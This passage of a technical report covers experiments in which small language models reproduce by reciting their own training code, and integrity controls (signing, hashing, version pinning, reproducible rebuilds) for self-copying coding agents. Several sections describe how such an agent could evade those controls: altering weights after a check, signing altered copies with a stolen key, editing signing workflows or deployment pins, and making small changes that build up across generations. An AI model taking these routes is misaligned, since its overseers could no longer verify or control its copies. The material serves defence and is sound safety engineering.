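4. The box runs the recorded text as the genome of the next generation.

The box never inspects or corrects a genome, and it stops programs from reading their parents' weight files, so a child inherits only what its parent recites. Mutations arise because language models write partly at random, and even a well-trained one occasionally gets a character wrong.

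Claude Opus 5.5, working as Hintze's coding agent, wrote the first founder, a genome of 1,791 characters. Over three generations, 43 of 60 recitations were exact, an error rate of about one character in 5,000. Every mutant failed, including one that saved its new model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the box could not find it. The same fragility to copying errors has kept computer viruses from evolving.

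Hintze then added a thousand characters of comments, which Python ignores. A mutant that had "evs." in place of "ever" in a comment worked normally. All 20 of its children inherited the misspelling, and so did all 20 children of one of them.

Even an exact copy of the genome did not produce an identical model, because training started from new random weights each time. Parent and child would therefore have different weight hashes even when their genome hashes matched. An integrity check for this kind of reproduction would have to compare genomes, and it could not guarantee that two models trained from the same genome behave alike.

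### Selection for better copying

For natural selection to work, some mutations had to make small differences instead of killing their carriers. Hintze moved the training settings into 48 short lines of the genome and added a decoder that skips any line it cannot read. Damage to one line then changes a setting slightly. The population's founder was designed to copy itself inaccurately, and only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies.

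Each of the 100 models in a generation received the same computing budget, 40 trillion operations. Training used part of it, and each offspring required another trillion. The founder used 15.6 trillion on training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 models from them at random, whether or not they worked.

After 16 generations, the share of exact copies had risen to 92 percent. If errors occur independently at each character, the error rate fell from about one in 950 characters to about one in 33,000. The population nearly failed in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce.

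Two mutations explain most of the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which merged two of the 48 lines into one that the decoder could not read. The first mutation made the network slightly wider and lengthened its training. Training then took more compute, so the model with this mutation produced 21 offspring instead of 24, but 12 of them were exact copies instead of 2. The second mutation raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the model with it made 21 exact copies out of 25. All 88 working models in the last generation inherited both mutations.

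An earlier run shows that the outcome depends heavily on how parents are selected. In that run, Hintze favored parents that used less training. A mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

### What drifts when selection ignores it

Hintze also followed single lineages for hundreds of steps. In each step a few children competed, and the best one replaced the parent even if it was worse than the parent.

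One genome contained 100 facts written as questions and answers. Selection favored accurate and efficient copying but did not depend on the facts. After 300 steps, 26 of them had mutated. For example, "Sport" had become "Sporo" in a question about the sport played at Wimbledon. The model still answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. At this rate, half of the facts would have changed after about 690 steps.

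A second genome carried a shortened story by Ambrose Bierce. Two deletions cut the story from 2,141 characters to 1,282, so every later copy took fewer resources to make. Eventually, making a copy took less than one twenty-thousandth of the resources it had taken at the start. The models in this lineage also stopped using attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to what came before, because they could recite one fixed text without it.

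The third genome did contain something that selection favored, a table of 64 letters that controlled a player in a simple game. The player had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The genome also contained a routine designed to change about four of the table's letters in each child and nothing else in the text. The founder handled 47.5 percent of the blocks correctly, and after 107 steps a descendant handled all of them correctly. Meanwhile, a mutation outside the table doubled the resources needed for copying, and another damaged the routine so that it could no longer write three of the 12 letters it used.

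Like the 100 facts, a safety instruction that has no effect on how often an agent gets copied can be lost through drift. Comparing a hash of the whole genome at every step would have preserved all 100 facts. Drift was unusually strong in these lineages, though, because each consisted of one model at a time and always discarded the parent. In a large population, many models would still have carried the original facts.

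### Weights that mutate

In the next experiments, children inherited their parents' weights and needed no training. The model still wrote out a program from memory, but this program loaded the parent's weight file, changed a few weights at random and saved the result as the child. An error in writing out the program could make reproduction fail, but only changes to the weights passed to later generations.

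The recited text again included a table for the block game. Each additional block a model handled correctly, out of 80, raised its expected number of children by 20 percent. Hintze started 100 populations of 100 models from each of four founders and ran the populations for up to 5,000 generations. Each model had 10,761 weights, and the founders differed only in how often they changed a weight. The founders handled half of the blocks correctly, and about 90 percent of the models could reproduce at first.

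| Chance of changing any one weight | Average changes per copy | Models able to reproduce at the end | Average score at the end | Best population's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.08 | Most populations had died out | 57% | 65% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11 | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 75% | 57% | 68% |

At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, half of them by about generation 1,300. Biologists call this process mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate in a small population faster than selection can remove them. Code made up 70 percent of the recited text, so most mutations that changed the text changed the code, which the model needed in order to reproduce. At the second-highest rate, 12 populations died out.

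The surviving populations improved a little at the game and then stalled. Lower mutation rates damaged the code less but also produced fewer improvements to the table. At none of the four rates did a population come close to the perfect score that the lineage with the targeted routine reached in 107 steps.

Another 12 populations at the highest mutation rate escaped extinction by ceasing to mutate. In all 12, independently, the line of code that altered the weights had gained the characters "#0" near its beginning. Python treats everything after a "#" as a comment, so the program skipped the alteration and saved the parent's weights unchanged. The mutation rate setting was still in place but had no effect. For 20 generations in a row, every child had exactly the same weights as its parent.

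Selection led these populations to copy themselves faithfully without a verifier. Integrity checks aim for the same state, but they compare each copy with an approved founder. The frozen populations instead preserved whatever unapproved model their ancestors had become by the time mutation stopped. Every child would match its parent, but neither would match the founder's hash.

Hintze also tried to prevent freezing by giving no children to any model identical to its parent. All 80 populations under this rule died out, either through meltdown or because too few children differed from their parents.

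### Why selection favours exact copying

Suppose two kinds of model are equally good at the block game and produce the same number of children. One copies itself exactly, while the other makes a fatal error in a quarter of its copies. The exact copier then has 1.33 times as many working children. If it starts as 1 percent of the population, it becomes the majority after 16 generations. The error-prone kind can prevent this only if one of its mutations gives it a large enough advantage before then.

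*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) tested this conflict in Avida. Among populations with fixed mutation rates, those with about 4.6 mutations per copy adapted best over 15,000 generations. But when programs with this rate competed against otherwise identical programs that never mutated, the mutating programs went extinct in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations.

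When the mutation rate was free to evolve, it fell to less than a hundredth of the best long-term value. Populations that started above the optimum dropped past it and ended up far less fit than populations whose rate stayed fixed there. Selection acts on the immediate damage from mutations, not on improvements they might bring later.

In living things this process stops before errors reach zero, because accurate copying uses energy and because chance outweighs very small advantages. This limit doesn't apply to computers, where an exact copy of a file takes the least work to make and changing the weights takes extra code.

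A network that has to learn to copy is closer to the biological case. Shvartzman and Ram evolved 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to copy a 100-bit string that encoded its own design and to recognise handwritten digits. Its score on the digits determined its expected number of offspring. The mutation rate fell 175-fold, to 0.04 errors per copy. Copying and recognition shared the same training effort, so better copying could mean worse recognition.

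Occasionally a mutation made copying less accurate. One moved a layer of the network from copying to recognition, which raised the recognition score from 93 to 96 percent but also raised the error rate from below 0.02 to 5.5 per copy. Only 6 percent of the resulting offspring could run. In one of them, further mutations happened to reverse the damage, and three new mutations from this offspring later spread to the entire population. An error-prone variant can therefore have a lasting effect on the population even if it disappears almost at once.

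The argument for exact copying assumes that most changes are harmful. Clune and colleagues found that near-optimal mutation rates evolved in a simplified world where a population could improve step by step without first getting worse. Changes to the notes that agents pass on are more like mutations in that world than like changes to machine code. An agent writes its notes deliberately, a bad line rarely stops the agent from working, and inherited notes made a small model much more successful in Anthropic's tests with household devices. Selection may keep an agent's weights free of random changes, but it doesn't similarly favor agents that stop changing their notes.

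### A model that teaches its child

A capable language model's knowledge cannot fit into a genome of a few thousand characters. Hintze therefore tested whether such a model could pass on its knowledge by teaching. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a 0.6-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens. It was too small to write a working genome, so Hintze first trained it to recite a genome 14,258 characters long.

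This genome contains two programs. One has the parent write a large amount of text with no prompt. The other creates a child with random weights and trains it on this text to predict each next token with the same probabilities as its parent. The child is also trained from time to time to recite the genome.

The child learned the genome long before it acquired the parent's knowledge. After training on 2 billion tokens, it produced 13 working genomes in 16 attempts, and 11 of those were exact copies. But on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, it recovered only 36 percent of the parent's margin over random guessing. For example, if guessing scores 25 percent on a test and the parent scores 65, the child would score about 39. The child correctly answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with 79 for the parent.

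The losses were uneven. The child did best on text similar to what the parent generates without a prompt, and it was more likely to have learned the facts about which the parent was most confident. Rare knowledge seldom appears in the training text, so the child has little chance to learn it. A hash of the genome would not detect these losses, because a child can reproduce the genome exactly and still lack most of its parent's abilities.

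More training would help, but it is unclear how much. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41 percent recovery, but a straight line, which would keep rising, fits the data equally well. Making the child took about two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a high-end gaming card. Hintze estimates that making 100 children with five times as much training would occupy one such gaming card for four and a half years. Hintze studied only one generation in detail and expects each later generation to lose more.

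### From tiny models to agents

Hintze concludes that large models are unlikely to evolve by copying their weights with random mutations, because selection favours copies that stop mutating. The evidence is stronger than one author's experiments would usually provide, because the Avida programs and the digit-recognising networks also evolved towards fewer errors. However, Hintze tested only four mutation rates and a few other settings, on models that did little except output one program.

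The result could depend on model size. Large models tolerate small changes to their weights, so meltdown would be slower and exact copying would have less of an advantage. This matters little for agents that copy weight files in the ordinary way, because such copying introduces almost no random errors.

A more serious limitation is that the program mutated the weights without regard to what they did, so it damaged the copying code along with the table for the game. The experiment succeeded when the program changed only the table. An agent that can program would be even more selective, since it could leave its copying software alone, try out a change elsewhere and keep it only if it worked. The meltdown and freezing results apply to blind mutation, so they give little reassurance about an agent that edits its successors on purpose.

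Hintze discusses but did not test the most realistic combination, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then fine-tunes the copy on a text that it also passes on and revises. Hintze calls this process "Lamarckian self-modification". The child would keep nearly everything its parent knew, and making it would take one fine-tuning run. Other researchers have built parts of the process, such as models that write their own training data, but Hintze knows of no experiment in which models inherit, vary and select the text. If the extra training usually helped, selection would no longer favour exact copies, because lineages that kept changing would outcompete those that stopped.

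## Hashing and signing the weights

The weights should be identical in every copy of the coding agent, so they are the easiest part to check. Suppose the software company runs an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on its own servers, and a program called the launcher starts every new copy. The launcher can act as the verifier if it has a trustworthy record of the files the company approved, which model signing supplies. A company that rents its model from a provider can't make this check because it never receives the weight file.

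### One signature for a whole release

A model release is a folder of files. The weights of a large model usually fill several files, and others hold settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments the model reads. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signature over a manifest, which lists the files and their hashes. It advises against signing each file separately because users would have to collect and check many signatures, and the files could get out of sync.

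The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) turned this into a standard format, OpenSSF Model Signing or OMS. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, it works with any type of model file. Signing a release takes four steps:

1. The signing program lists the files in the release and computes a hash of each one.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a manifest.
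3. It signs the manifest with the developer's secret key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged.

The toy model with four weights shows why one signature is enough for several files. Its weight file had the hash 4. Suppose its settings file has the hash 10 and a third file, a text template, has the hash 20. Applying the same toy hash function to this list gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 84, which leaves a remainder of 18 after division by 33. The developer raises 18 to the power of 7, the secret exponent, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 6, as the signature. Anyone can cube 6, divide by 33 and get 18 back as the remainder. If someone edits the template and its hash becomes 21, the hash of the list also changes to 21 and no longer matches the signature.

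CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. Similarly, the software company might sign a version of the agent that nobody tested. To prevent this, it should hash the agent's files before the safety tests begin and sign them afterwards only if the hashes still match.

### Identities and the public log

A developer who signs with an ordinary key has to keep it secret for years. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, removes that need by tying each signature to an account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for models. The signer, a person or an automated program, first logs in to prove its identity. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to a signing key and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into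 a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. A verifier that later confirms the signature is in the log can accept it even though the certificate has expired.

The log also exposes misuse. If a rogue employee signs an altered agent in the company's name, the entry is public. But the log doesn't block the signature, and the documentation for Sigstore's signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), advises signers to monitor the log for unexpected entries. Delays matter because an altered agent that doubled in number every hour would have more than a thousand copies if no one read the log for ten hours.

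Anyone with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account can make a valid Sigstore signature, including an agent that has such an account. The launcher therefore has to specify whose signature it will accept, and the tool's verification command requires that identity. When signing is automated on GitHub, the identity can be a workflow, a file in a code repository that lists commands to run. Coding agents routinely edit repository files, and one that can change the signing workflow can get altered weights signed under the company's identity, so the workflow belongs in a repository that the agent can't edit.

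### Checking a copy before it starts

When the coding agent asks for four copies of itself, the launcher first confirms that the company's release team signed the manifest. It then hashes every file on the disk and compares each hash with the one in the manifest. It loads the model only if they all match. If the parent agent has altered even one weight, the hash of the file containing that weight won't match, and none of the four copies will start.

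CoSAI recommends checking a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The second check matters more for self-copying agents, because an agent that alters its own files does so after the download.

The launcher also has to block the model from starting when the signing tool reports a mismatch error. If it records the error and starts the model anyway, the check offers no protection. Engineers call a check "fail-closed" if nothing runs unless the check succeeds.

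### Who signs and who checks in 2026

Some large publishers now routinely sign their models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model just before publishing it in its NGC catalogue, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model hub, Kaggle, has also adopted the format. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but describes the feature as experimental.

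Signature checking has not kept up with signing. Kliukovkin noted in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) that enforcing signatures on the servers that download and run models was still a manual job. NVIDIA's software for running models, for example, automatically compares the files it downloads with expected checksums but leaves the signature to the user. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells the user to look up the exact version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a command. The command checks a separate copy of the model in its own folder, so a successful result confirms that NVIDIA published those files but doesn't control what the running software loads.

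According to Sigstore, users can also leave verification to the hub that hosts the model. This is reasonable if they are worried about a tampered upload, but it doesn't help against a coding agent that edits the files on the company's servers, because the hub can check only the copy it hosts.

Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models. One KServe component handles every byte of a model downloaded from ordinary cloud storage. It would compare the files with an expected hash or verify their signature, and refuse to continue if the check failed. This would be a good place for the software company's verifier, since the agent has no part in running the component. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

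### Checking 140 gigabytes at every start

The company's model takes up 140 gigabytes, and ordinary hashing is slow at that size. SHA-256 works through a file in order, because each step needs the result of the one before. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) reports that a Python tool that checks models before loading them took 3.3 seconds for one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes). *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing an 8.6-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At *Modelstamp*'s rate or *Sentry*'s slowest, hashing 140 gigabytes would take about seven minutes.

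A seven-minute check matters more when the model would otherwise start quickly. Kliukovkin measured 40.7 minutes to download a file of this size from cloud storage and get a first answer from the model. Hashing the data as it arrives adds less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, or under three seconds here, while reading the whole file again after the download adds up to 53 percent. A server that still has the files from an earlier start needs only 11.7 seconds, and it has no download during which to do the hashing. The coding agent's copies will mostly start this way. A seven-minute check would make each start more than 35 times longer, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to switch it off.

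The simplest way to hash very large files faster is to hash portions of them separately, which CoSAI suggests and Sigstore's tool supports. Sixteen processor cores working on different portions would cut the time from seven minutes to about 26 seconds, if the disk could supply the data fast enough.

Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the model. Their system, Sentry, loads the model into the GPU's memory and cuts it into blocks of 8,192 bytes. Thousands of small programs hash the blocks at the same time. Sentry then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, after Ralph Merkle, who also suggested encrypting the blueprints of nanomachines. The signer has to build the tree in the same way, because the tree's final hash differs from an ordinary hash of the whole file.

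Sentry also has to handle model layers that are scattered across GPU memory. Copying them into one continuous block before hashing would have used another 8.6 gigabytes for the largest model tested. The best version keeps a table of each layer's location and reads the weights in place, which needed only 54 megabytes extra. It hashed the weights 11 to 269 times faster than a CPU did. The speedup was smallest for SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions.

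Sentry can also use a lattice hash, which adds the hashes of the blocks together instead of pairing them. Addition gives the same total in any order, so small layers don't have to wait for large ones. Each block is hashed together with its position, because otherwise someone could rearrange the blocks without changing the total. If one block changes, the signer can subtract its old hash and add the new one.

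Speedups of this size would reduce seven minutes to seconds, but they may not carry over unchanged to the company's model. The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested has 1.6 billion parameters and fits easily on one 48-gigabyte GPU, while the company's model would need at least three.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a system designed at Intel for larger models. It loads a model that doesn't fit into GPU memory one chunk at a time, hashes each chunk, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. Several GPUs can share the chunks. Spoczynski and Melara write that the system cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. This is physically possible, because they put the speed of the link between a computer's main memory and its GPU at 32 gigabytes per second, so moving 100 gigabytes takes about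 three seconds.

Their system can also save time by rechecking only the parts of a model that have changed. A 140-gigabyte model split into 8,192-byte blocks has about 17 million blocks, in a tree about 25 levels high. If one block changes, the signer needs to hash only that block and about 25 pairs of hashes. This is useful to a developer who has just fine-tuned a few layers and knows which ones, but much less useful to the launcher, which has to hash everything because it can't trust an agent's report of what has changed.

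### Changes after the check

A file can change after it passes the check but before the model uses it. Kliukovkin's proposed check runs once, when the model server first starts. The files then sit in a storage area that other programs in the same group may share, and a malicious program could alter them there. If the model server crashes and restarts by itself, it reloads the files without a new check. The design reduces the risk by giving the model server read-only access, but it relies on the other programs being trustworthy.

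This assumption excludes neighbours like the coding agent, which runs commands as part of its job. If those commands run on the machine that stores the weights, with permission to write to that folder, the agent can wait for the check to finish and then change the weights. The company can prevent this by running the agent's tools on a different machine. Hashing the weights in GPU memory also helps, because the check then covers the weights the model is about to use instead of a file on disk.

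### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature ties exact bytes to a key or account, but CoSAI notes that it doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on training and data. A developer can add claims to the signed record, such as a score on a safety test. The signature then proves who made those claims, and users who learn that a claim was false can stop trusting that developer.

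A signature also doesn't prove that the signed file is the one in use, because a launcher could check one folder and load another. Even the right file may behave differently after an update to the software that loads it, so Dhekne's tool also records the software environment. Many people run a quantized version of a model, usually made by someone other than the model's developer. The developer's signature doesn't cover that file, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. Proving what a machine has loaded requires attestation.

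A signature does not show that anyone has checked it. NVIDIA's catalogue, for example, puts a "Signed" badge next to signed models whether or not any customer verifies the signature.

### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals the signing key can make any file pass the signature check. CoSAI cites the SolarWinds incident, in which attackers distributed malicious code inside signed software updates, as an example. For self-copying agents, the consequences would be worse than one bad release. An agent with the company's key could evolve while passing every check, by altering its weights in each generation, signing each new version and keeping whichever changes got it copied more often.

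Storing the signing key in a dedicated hardware device makes it much harder to steal, and Sigstore's tool supports such devices. But an agent that takes over the computer connected to the device may still be able to use it to produce signatures. Short-lived certificates leave no long-term key to steal, though a stolen login can still be used to produce signatures while it remains valid. With either method, the company can require a second person to approve each signature.

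Some tools use a single secret for both signing and checking, and Dhekne's offers this as an option. It suits a small team that trusts all its machines, but it's a poor choice for self-copying agents because every server that can check a copy could also forge an approval. With a public-key signature, the launcher holds only the public key, which the agent can't use to forge an approval. But if the agent could replace that key with its own, the launcher would accept copies the agent had signed.

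If the key is stolen, the company has to revoke it by telling every launcher to stop accepting it. Revocation also disables the good versions signed with that key, so the company has to sign them again. A transparency log limits this disruption by recording when each signature was made, so launchers can keep accepting signatures from before the theft. A launcher that never receives the revocation notice will keep accepting the thief's signatures. Sharif has submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft includes rules for managing model-signing keys throughout their life, but it is one individual's proposal and not yet a standard.

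### Old versions that still pass

Suppose nobody steals the key, but the company discovers that version A of its agent misleads reviewers. It fixes the fault and signs version B. The signature on version A is still valid, because the bytes haven't changed and the company did sign them. It can still be verified after its Sigstore certificate expires, which is partly what the log is for. If the launcher checks only signatures, it will accept both versions. And if misleading reviewers gets version A copied more often, selection will favour it over version B.

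The launcher must therefore check which versions the company currently approves. Kliukovkin's proposal includes digest pinning, in which each deployment's settings specify the hash the files must have. When the company changes the pinned hash from version A's to version B's, the launcher rejects version A despite its valid signature. Pinning also catches mistakes in which a name such as "latest" points to the wrong version.

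Pinning is only as safe as the settings that contain the hash, and Kliukovkin assumes attackers can't edit them. An agent with permission to change deployment settings could pin an altered version of itself. The company is best off using both methods, because the signature limits the agent to versions the release team has approved at some point, and the pin selects the current one.

A machine that is cut off from the company won't receive a new pin. An expiry date in the signed manifest would help, because the launcher could enforce it without a connection. Maruseac and colleagues describe an optional section of the OMS format for custom information, which could hold the date once it is supported. The launcher would also need a clock that the agent can't turn back.

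### Files left out of the signature

Besides the weights, a release contains a chat template, which arranges instructions and messages into the form the model expects, and a configuration file, which may set how much randomness the model uses when it chooses words. Two copies with identical weights can behave differently if these files differ, and new copies that start from the parent's folder inherit the difference.

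Developers often sign or hash model files but leave templates and configuration files weakly protected, as Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) point out in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. In the toy release, the edited template changed the manifest's hash only because the developer had listed the template there. If the manifest had listed only the weight file, the signature would have remained valid.

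Some files can safely go unchecked. Sigstore's tool ignores the files that Git, a version-control program, uses for its own records, and IBM's instructions also exclude them because they don't affect the model. CoSAI also allows a user to check only some of the listed files, which saves time if a hub offers the same weights in several formats. The launcher must then load no files except those it has checked.

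A launcher that checks only the files listed in the manifest will not detect a file that someone adds later. IBM tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any files before they verify a model, and CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject uploads containing files that the manifest doesn't list. The software company can be stricter by having its launcher copy the listed files into an empty folder, check them there and give the model access to nothing else from the release.

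## Rebuilding a model to check its origin

A signature shows who released a model file, but not how they made it. Suppose the software company wants a version of its coding agent that is cheaper to run, and has the agent quantize its own weights to fewer bits. The new file is about 40 gigabytes instead of 140, so its hash can't match the signed one. The release team could sign the new file, but if the agent altered a few thousand weights during the conversion, the team would be signing those changes too. The team can check for such changes by repeating the conversion on a machine the agent can't reach and comparing the two files.

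### Reproducible builds in ordinary software

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the machine code that users run. An attacker who controls the compiling machine can add code to the program without changing the source, and the publisher will then sign the result. Rebuilding the program on another machine and comparing the two results exposes the addition, provided that untampered builds always give the same bytes. According to *Definitions* by Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes this method, the rebuild must use the same source code, build environment and build instructions as the original.

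The build environment includes the compiler's version and settings. A newer compiler often produces different machine code from the same source, so the publisher should supply a record of the environment with the program. Many other differences between builds have trivial causes, such as the time of the build or the order of files on a disk, and programmers can remove them.

Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, has shown that software can be rebuilt identically on a large scale. Its continuous tests build each package twice in deliberately different environments. In one Debian release for PC processors, 33,222 packages, or 96.9 percent, came out identical, according to Reproducible Builds. Debian made reproducibility a requirement in May 2026. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's next release would exclude new packages that nobody could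 reproduce and updates that made a reproducible package unreproducible.

Debian still allows exceptions. Gevers also pointed out that the continuous tests are stress tests, while a separate service uses the recorded environments to rebuild the packages Debian ships. The rebuild test is easier to pass, but it is the one that matters to users.

Other software is much less reproducible. Developers often distribute programs, including the scaffolds of AI agents, as Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study in which Oreofe Solarin sampled 2,000 code repositories with instructions for building a Docker image. Only 56 percent produced an image, and 2.7 percent of those produced the same bytes when built twice without changes to the build configuration.

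### The inputs of a quantized model

Quantizing the toy model with the weights 12, 7, 30 and 5 shows why models are harder to rebuild than most programs. The quantizer stores each weight as a four-bit whole number, from 0 to 15, and the model multiplies all of these numbers by one shared scale when it runs. The quantizer searches for the scale that causes the least error and chooses a value very close to 2.

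Suppose one computer calculates the scale as 2.0000001 and another as 1.9999999. Dividing the weight 7 by the first scale gives slightly less than 3.5, which rounds to 3. Dividing it by the second gives slightly more than 3.5, which rounds to 4. The weight 5 likewise becomes 2 on the first computer and 3 on the second. The first computer stores 6, 3, 15 and 2, and the second stores 6, 4, 15 and 3. The toy hash is 32 for the first file and 5 for the second, although nobody tampered with either conversion.

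Liu and Tsai describe a quantized file Q as the output of a transformation T with five inputs:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

- W is the model's weights at full precision.
- θ is the recipe, which sets how many bits each part of the model gets.
- C is the calibration data, statistics collected by running the model on sample text to find out which weights matter most.
- M is everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer and the chat template.
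- E is the build environment: the version of the quantizing program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor.

A developer's signature on the original weights fixes only W, which leaves many possible versions of Q.

### Rebuilding popular quantized models

Liu and Tsai measured how many published models come with enough information for someone else to rebuild them. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and excluded two that contained no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded all the inputs needed for a rebuild.

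GGUF has no field for the build environment, which partly explains this zero. For 148 of the repositories, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were available somewhere. Nineteen model descriptions, 18 of them from two publishers, named the version of the quantizing program. None of the 198 gave the compiler, the processor type or the compiler setting that turned out to matter.

The two researchers then tried to rebuild eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four models. They chose a publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the model descriptions, which left out two settings, they could reproduce one of the eight.

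The first was the exact recipe. The descriptions named a standard mix of precisions, but in three of the models the publisher had stored some parts with more bits than that mix uses. Liu and Tsai could read the real recipe from the published files.

The second was a compiler setting that controls how the processor computes *a* × *b* + *c*. The processor can round once at the end, or round after the multiplication and again after the addition. If a computer keeps two significant digits, 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6 comes to 0.09 with one rounding. With two roundings, the product 1.69 becomes 1.7 and the answer is 0.1. Much smaller differences of this kind lead the search for the best scale to slightly different values.

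With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on a PC processor. The eighth came from an older version of the quantizing program, which adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce that file in any environment they tried. On an Apple processor, only five files matched. The two additional failures came from blocks of zeros that the two processors store differently, although the resulting weights are equal.

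In a separate test, telling the compiler to always round twice made all four formats identical on both processors. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or about 0.06 percent, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. Another developer had already proposed the setting for llama.cpp, the program that most of these publishers use, but it was not yet the default in September 2026.

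The calibration data was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed it for one model from the same sample text, and none of the 186 sets of values exactly matched the published ones, though the typical difference was only about 5 parts in 100,000. Quantizing the model with the recomputed data still changed 141 of its 335 blocks of weights. A publisher therefore has to supply the original calibration data and list its hash in the signed manifest.

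The software company can meet all these requirements fairly easily. It can fix the compiler setting, keep the recipe and the calibration data, and have a second machine repeat the agent's conversion before anyone signs the result.

### Exact and approximate matches

When honest rebuilds differ, a verifier could accept any file that comes close enough. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering this would let through. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, changing only the compiler setting altered 0.22 percent of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Other honest changes to the environment had larger effects. A threshold loose enough to accept all of these rebuilds would also have accepted about two million small alterations scattered at random.

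A few well-chosen changes can do more harm than millions of random ones. Liu and Tsai slightly adjusted the weights for a single word, keeping every change below the threshold, and the altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. Their measure of closeness depends only on the number and size of the changes, but the effect on behaviour also depends on which weights change and in which direction. An exact comparison would catch such an attack because it rejects any change.

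Tolerance is especially risky in a lineage. If each successor only has to come close to a rebuild made from its parent's weights, a small alteration that passes in one generation becomes part of the starting point for the next, and the agent can then add another. After a hundred generations, the lineage could differ from one without these alterations by up to a hundred times the tolerance. In the Price equation, the difference *d* between parent and copy would be small each time but could always have the same sign. Comparing every generation with the founder would prevent this, but only for copies that are not supposed to change.

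Rebuilding a random sample of an otherwise reproducible file takes less work than rebuilding all of it, but this too is less likely to catch an attacker who changes little. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of weights in the format that Liu and Tsai studied. If an attacker alters 100 of them, a verifier has to rebuild about 810,000 blocks to have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. If the attacker alters only one, the verifier has to rebuild 95 percent of the file for the same chance.

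### Why two training runs diverge

Quantization reads a finished model once, while training changes the weights over thousands of steps. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so one early rounding difference can affect every later step.

Many of these differences come from addition, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Computers store most numbers in training as floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and has to add 100, 4 and 4. From left to right, 100 + 4 is 104, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 100 + 8 is 108, which rounds to 110.

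A GPU splits a long sum into parts and works on them at the same time. The gradient is the set of numbers that determines how a training step will change the weights. *FoldAttention* (2026) explains that many groups of processing threads contribute to each part of the gradient, and that the order in which they finish determines its last bits. That order can differ between two runs on the same machine.

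Both runs can start from the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and still add numbers in different orders. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), stable runs with the same seed and settings differed by up to about 0.02 nats at the end, a small difference in how well the models predicted text. In some unstable runs, the order of addition could determine whether training stalled.

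Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish two degrees of repeatability. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. A reproducible one also gives that result on different hardware. This is harder because processors differ in how they order sums, round combined operations, treat numbers very close to zero and generate random numbers. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) identifies splitting a model across different numbers of GPUs as a major source of different results, and offers replacement routines that add the parts in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs.

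### What repeatable training costs

Forcing a GPU to add in a fixed order makes some of its parts wait for others. *DASH* (2026) reports that this can reduce the speed of attention, one of the most computationally intensive operations in a language model, by up to 37.9 percent. Better scheduling made the slowest part of the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times as fast.

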